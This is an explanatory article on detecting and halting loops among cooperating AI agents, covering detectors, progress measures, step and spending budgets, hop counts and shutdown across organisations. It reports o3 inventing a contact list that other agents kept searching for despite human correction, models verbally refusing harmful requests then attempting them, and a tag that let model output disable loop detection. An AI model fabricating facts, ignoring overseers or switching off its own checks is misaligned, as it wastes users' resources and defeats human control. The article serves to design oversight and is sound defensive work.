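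One exact-matching rule does fire on the paragraph dispute, but it responds to the editing tool's output rather than to the dispute itself. *Module loop_detector* flags an agent that uses one tool five times with different input and gets an identical result each time. If the editing tool returns "saved" after every edit, the rule fires at either agent's fifth edit. It would also fire on an agent that had just saved five different files.

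### Comparing meanings and counting progress

An embedding can represent a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. In the paragraph dispute, each version should be closer in meaning to the one two edits earlier than to the one just before it. A detector could flag a loop when this pattern continues for several edits. This test would be the same as the periodicity score for repeated paraphrases, but would compare meaning instead of characters.

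The threshold is hard to set. The two sides' versions differ by only one clause, so all of them may have similar embeddings. Successive drafts of a slowly improving text are also similar, so a rule that fires whenever versions are similar would stop useful editing.

A monitor could also track how varied an agent's recent actions are. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues compared this variety in runs that looped and runs that didn't. Variety began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agent started repeating itself, so a drop could serve as an early warning. However, they studied agents working alone. Two agents in a dispute could each keep doing varied work while undoing each other's changes, so this measure might miss the loop.

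The simplest way to detect the loop over the paragraph is to count how many of the two requirements, simplicity and an accurate statement of the limits, each version meets. Every version meets exactly one, so the count is no higher after six edits than after the first, whatever words the agents used. The detector should measure progress per edit rather than per minute, or it would also fire during the build. A rule that counts only edits can't detect a deadlock, in which no agent edits anything, so it also needs a deadline.

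A case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace, shows why such a count is useful. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Four agents were organising an event in 2025 when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others then treated the file as proof that the list existed.

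The agents spent four days looking for a contact list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it. Exact matching might never have detected the loop, because the agents could have searched differently each time, but the number of contacts found would have stayed at zero throughout.

### How reliable are the detectors?

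Measured error rates for these detectors are hard to find, and their limits appear to be set by judgement. According to a comment in *session pattern checks*, the code of one such detector, its limits are cautious so that they don't end a healthy long session. Raising the limits would reduce false alarms but waste more time before a problem was detected.

In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) applied the rule of flagging three identical calls in a row to seven models on four tasks. When the models didn't first reflect on the request, the rule flagged 9 of 28 runs. In one, the agent correctly calculated the average profit from a file, then recalculated it until the run ended at the ten-turn limit. Yu and colleagues call these runs livelocks, but each involved only one agent. They didn't measure how often the rule misses a loop or flags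 useful work, and the models are old.

Loop detection may raise false alarms, because agents carrying out investigations repeated steps in more of their successful runs than their failed ones.

### A measure that has to run out

A detector can only suggest that a group is stuck, but some progress measures can guarantee that the work will end. Such a measure must have a lowest possible value, and every change must reduce it by at least some fixed amount d. If the measure starts at M and cannot fall below zero, there can be at most M/d changes.

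Suppose a project has 40 failing tests, and the software accepts a change only if it lowers that number by at least one. The software can then accept at most 40 changes, however the agents behave. Each reduction must have a fixed minimum size because a quantity can otherwise fall forever without reaching zero, as x and y did when two agents kept halving them.

The guarantee covers only accepted changes. An agent could keep submitting changes that fail the check indefinitely, so the software should also count rejected attempts and stop after a set number.

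The rule can end a loop without solving the problem. In the port dispute, suppose ten tests need port 8080 and ten need 9090. Changing the port fixes ten tests and breaks ten, so the software rejects the change, and the loop ends with half of the tests still failing. The rule also blocks some useful work, because reorganising a program may break several tests before it fixes any. Checking the number of failing tests after every fifth change, and undoing all five if it hasn't fallen, would allow for that.

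Open-ended tasks rarely have a measure like this. An agent told to "make the game better" always has something left to improve, and one told to "find the security flaws" doesn't know how many there are. A count of unresolved review comments can reach zero, but it can also grow, because a reviewer can add three comments for every one the editor resolves.

For such tasks, developers can estimate progress. *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) scores a group's work between 0 and 1. The score starts from one of four broad states: invalid, recoverable, partly successful or complete. The software then adds weighted terms for the share of subtasks finished, the recent trend and the quality of the latest step. It assesses the step's quality by using embeddings to compare the state of the work before and after it.

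Li and colleagues use the score to decide which model should take the next step, and a monitor could use a similar score to notice when a group has stalled. But such a score can't guarantee that the group will eventually stop, because it can fall as well as rise. If a group has finished 8 of 10 subtasks and its coordinator adds six more, the finished share drops from 80% to 50%. The drop might signal trouble, or the coordinator might just have understood the task better.

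The number of steps the agents have left always meets the conditions for a guarantee that they will stop, even in an open-ended task. Running out of steps ends the work but doesn't show whether the task is done.

### Why 25 steps can become 3,025

Most frameworks limit the number of steps in a run. Hou and colleagues list settings for this in LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The Agents SDK raises an error when a run reaches the limit. They found an application built on OpenAI's SDK that relied on a default of three rounds. Calute, a small framework, allows 25 tool calls per turn by default. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, allows 20 turns in its wrapper for OpenHands.

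These limits usually apply to a single run, while a group may consist of many. Suppose each run may take 25 steps and start three more runs, which may each start three more, to a depth of four:

| Depth | Runs | Steps allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 25 |
| 1 | 3 | 75 |
| 2 | 9 | 225 |
| 3 | 27 | 675 |
| 4 | 81 | 2,025 |
| Total | 121 | 3,025 |

A developer who set the limit at 25 has therefore allowed 121 times as many steps. If each hand-off starts a new run with a new counter, the total number of steps has no limit. In the example of the customer whose app crashed during a payment, each of the three support agents might use only four steps before passing the task on, so the task could circulate forever without any run coming close to 25. The steps can also continue without limit if the program that started a run treats reaching the limit as a failure and tries again.

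A budget for the whole group closes both gaps. The software can keep one counter for all the agents, but it has to reserve each agent's share before that agent starts. If agents only check how many steps remain, they can together exceed the limit. Alternatively, each run can divide its own remaining steps among the runs it starts. If the first run has 500 steps, the group can't exceed 500 however deeply the runs are nested, and no shared counter is needed. However, an agent that finishes early may leave steps unused while another runs out.

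A spending limit can also stop a loop that a limit on calls would miss. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro - Tool Call Looping Bug*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that an agent had called tools in a loop for up to 37 hours, and that 83 calls to the model on one day had cost more than £400. A £20 limit would have helped, but the agent would not have reached a limit of 100 calls a day. The report concerns one agent, and the same mistake would cost more with a group.

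A hop count limits how many times a task or message can move from agent to agent. The software attaches a number to the task or message, reduces it by one at each hand-off and stops passing the item on when the number reaches zero. Internet routers use this method to discard packets that travel in circles. With a limit of six, the support task would go round its circle of three agents twice and then stop. The limit stops circular hand-offs long before a generous budget would run out.

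Hop counts don't prevent branching. If every message draws three replies, a limit of four still permits 121 messages, by the same sum as in the table. The software should copy the count at each hand-off, because a model that rewrites the task as a new request might leave it out.

### What a wrong stop costs

A detector also fails when it stops useful work, and whether it is worth having depends on the limits that back it up. Suppose a company makes 1,000 runs a day, of which ten loop. A detector catches nine of these but also stops 2% of the other 990, or about 20, so more than two-thirds of its stops are mistakes.

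Suppose a detector catches 9 loops and wrongly stops 20 ordinary runs. If each loop would have wasted $50 before reaching a budget limit, and each wrongly stopped run loses $4 of work, the detector saves $450 and costs $80, so it is worthwhile. If the company lowers the limit so that a loop can waste only $5, the detector saves $45 and still costs $80. A tight budget can therefore make a detector unnecessary, provided that ordinary tasks fit within it. Long tasks may not fit, and wrongly stopping one loses more work.

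Pausing a run is less disruptive than ending it, because someone can resume it. In the example, a person would have to review 29 paused runs a day, which would take almost five hours at ten minutes each. If a more sensitive detector paused 10% of healthy runs, the reviews would take 18 hours a day.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum caseload for each reviewer. When cases exceed that limit, the system should slow down or pause its less important agents, or the organisation should add reviewers. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to test whether tired reviewers still catch them. Reviewers need the power to stop agents, since advice may not be enough. For example, people watching AI Village told the agents the truth for days without effect.

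Many detectors respond in stages, starting with a warning to the agent. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* can also hand the next turn to a stronger model, block the repeated call or stop the run. Its documentation warns against blocking without stopping, because a model can keep retrying the blocked call until some other limit ends the run. Developers can also exempt a tool that is harmless to call repeatedly, which would suit the agent waiting for a build.

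When a loop involves several agents, someone also has to decide which one to stop. If the editor and the reviewer each have their own detector, the agent whose detector reaches its threshold first will stop, and the other agent's version of the paragraph will remain even if it is worse. It would be safer to pause both agents, keep both versions and ask the person responsible to choose.

### Should the model decide when to stop?

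A developer can ask the model to stop when it is no longer making progress. A model can recognize that two differently worded edits cancel out, which a hash can't detect. Claude Code and Codex have no loop detection and trust the model, according to a comment in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*. According to the same comment, Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, tells the model to take a step back after repeated calls and stops the run only if the repetition continues. This is an outside developer's account, and the products may have changed.

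However, a model's statement that it has finished doesn't end a run unless the software acts on it, as with Ash's repeated promises to stop responding. Yu and colleagues found a related problem, in which models refused a harmful request in words and then attempted it anyway. They propose a separate software layer that sits between the model and its tools and can end a run. The layer caught unsafe actions when they replayed recorded runs, but they didn't test it on repeated actions, so the case for using it against loops rests on argument.

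That argument is strong for hard limits, because a step counter needs no understanding of the task and works the same way however persuasive or confused the model is. A model can still end its work early, which saves money, but it shouldn't be able to extend its own limit.

A detector in Google's coding tool Antigravity broke this rule. According to the error message quoted in a user's forum post, *Antigravity is down again*, the output could include a tag that switched off loop detection if the repetition was intentional. The user also mistook the stop for an outage and asked Google to fix the service. A person who can't tell a deliberate stop from a breakdown is likely to restart the run, which would restart the loop.

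Stopping an agent also has to stop everything it has started. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down a coordinating agent should shut down its helpers too. They also recommend a time limit for every helper, so that it ends by itself if the shutdown signal never arrives, and a limit on how many can run at once. The same measures should cover background scripts.

### Loops that cross organisations

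All of these limits assume that somebody controls the whole group. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations by the rules that the agents have in common:

| Situation | Who can stop the loop |
|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation |
| Several organisations share a platform and its rules | Each can stop its own agents, and the platform can pause or slow all of them |
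| Agents meet on the open internet with no shared rules | Each organisation can stop only its own agents |

A company can move from the first situation to the third without noticing. If it builds a customer service agent for people, and a customer uses their own agent to contact it, the two agents could thank each other indefinitely. Either side can end the loop by stopping its own agent. The company can't rely on a hop count, because the customer's software may not preserve it, but it can limit how many messages it accepts from one customer.

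When a loop involves many agents, stopping one's own agent is not enough to end it. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which shopping agents all switch to the cheapest seller. That seller raises its price in response to the surge in demand, the agents move together to the next seller, and the cycle repeats. A single buyer cannot stop the cycle by withdrawing, and the sellers do not control the buyers.

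The operator of a shared platform could watch for mass switching and slow or pause trading, as stock exchanges do in a crash. For a shared resource that agents are using up too fast, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger for such a pause secret so agents can't learn to stay just below it.

They also propose a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the transaction. This would give people time to step in, but agents would then be acting on older prices, which makes overshooting more likely. Having each agent check prices at its own random time would spread out the switching without that drawback. Their report is an analysis of existing research and practice, and they didn't test these controls on a market of language model agents.

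On the open internet, even the operator of a large service can halt only its own part of a loop. If the loop runs through several marketplaces and a public directory of tools, all their operators would have to act together to stop it. Reid and colleagues found that no standards body had convened such operators to agree on a procedure. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted a shared system and interrupted other companies' business.
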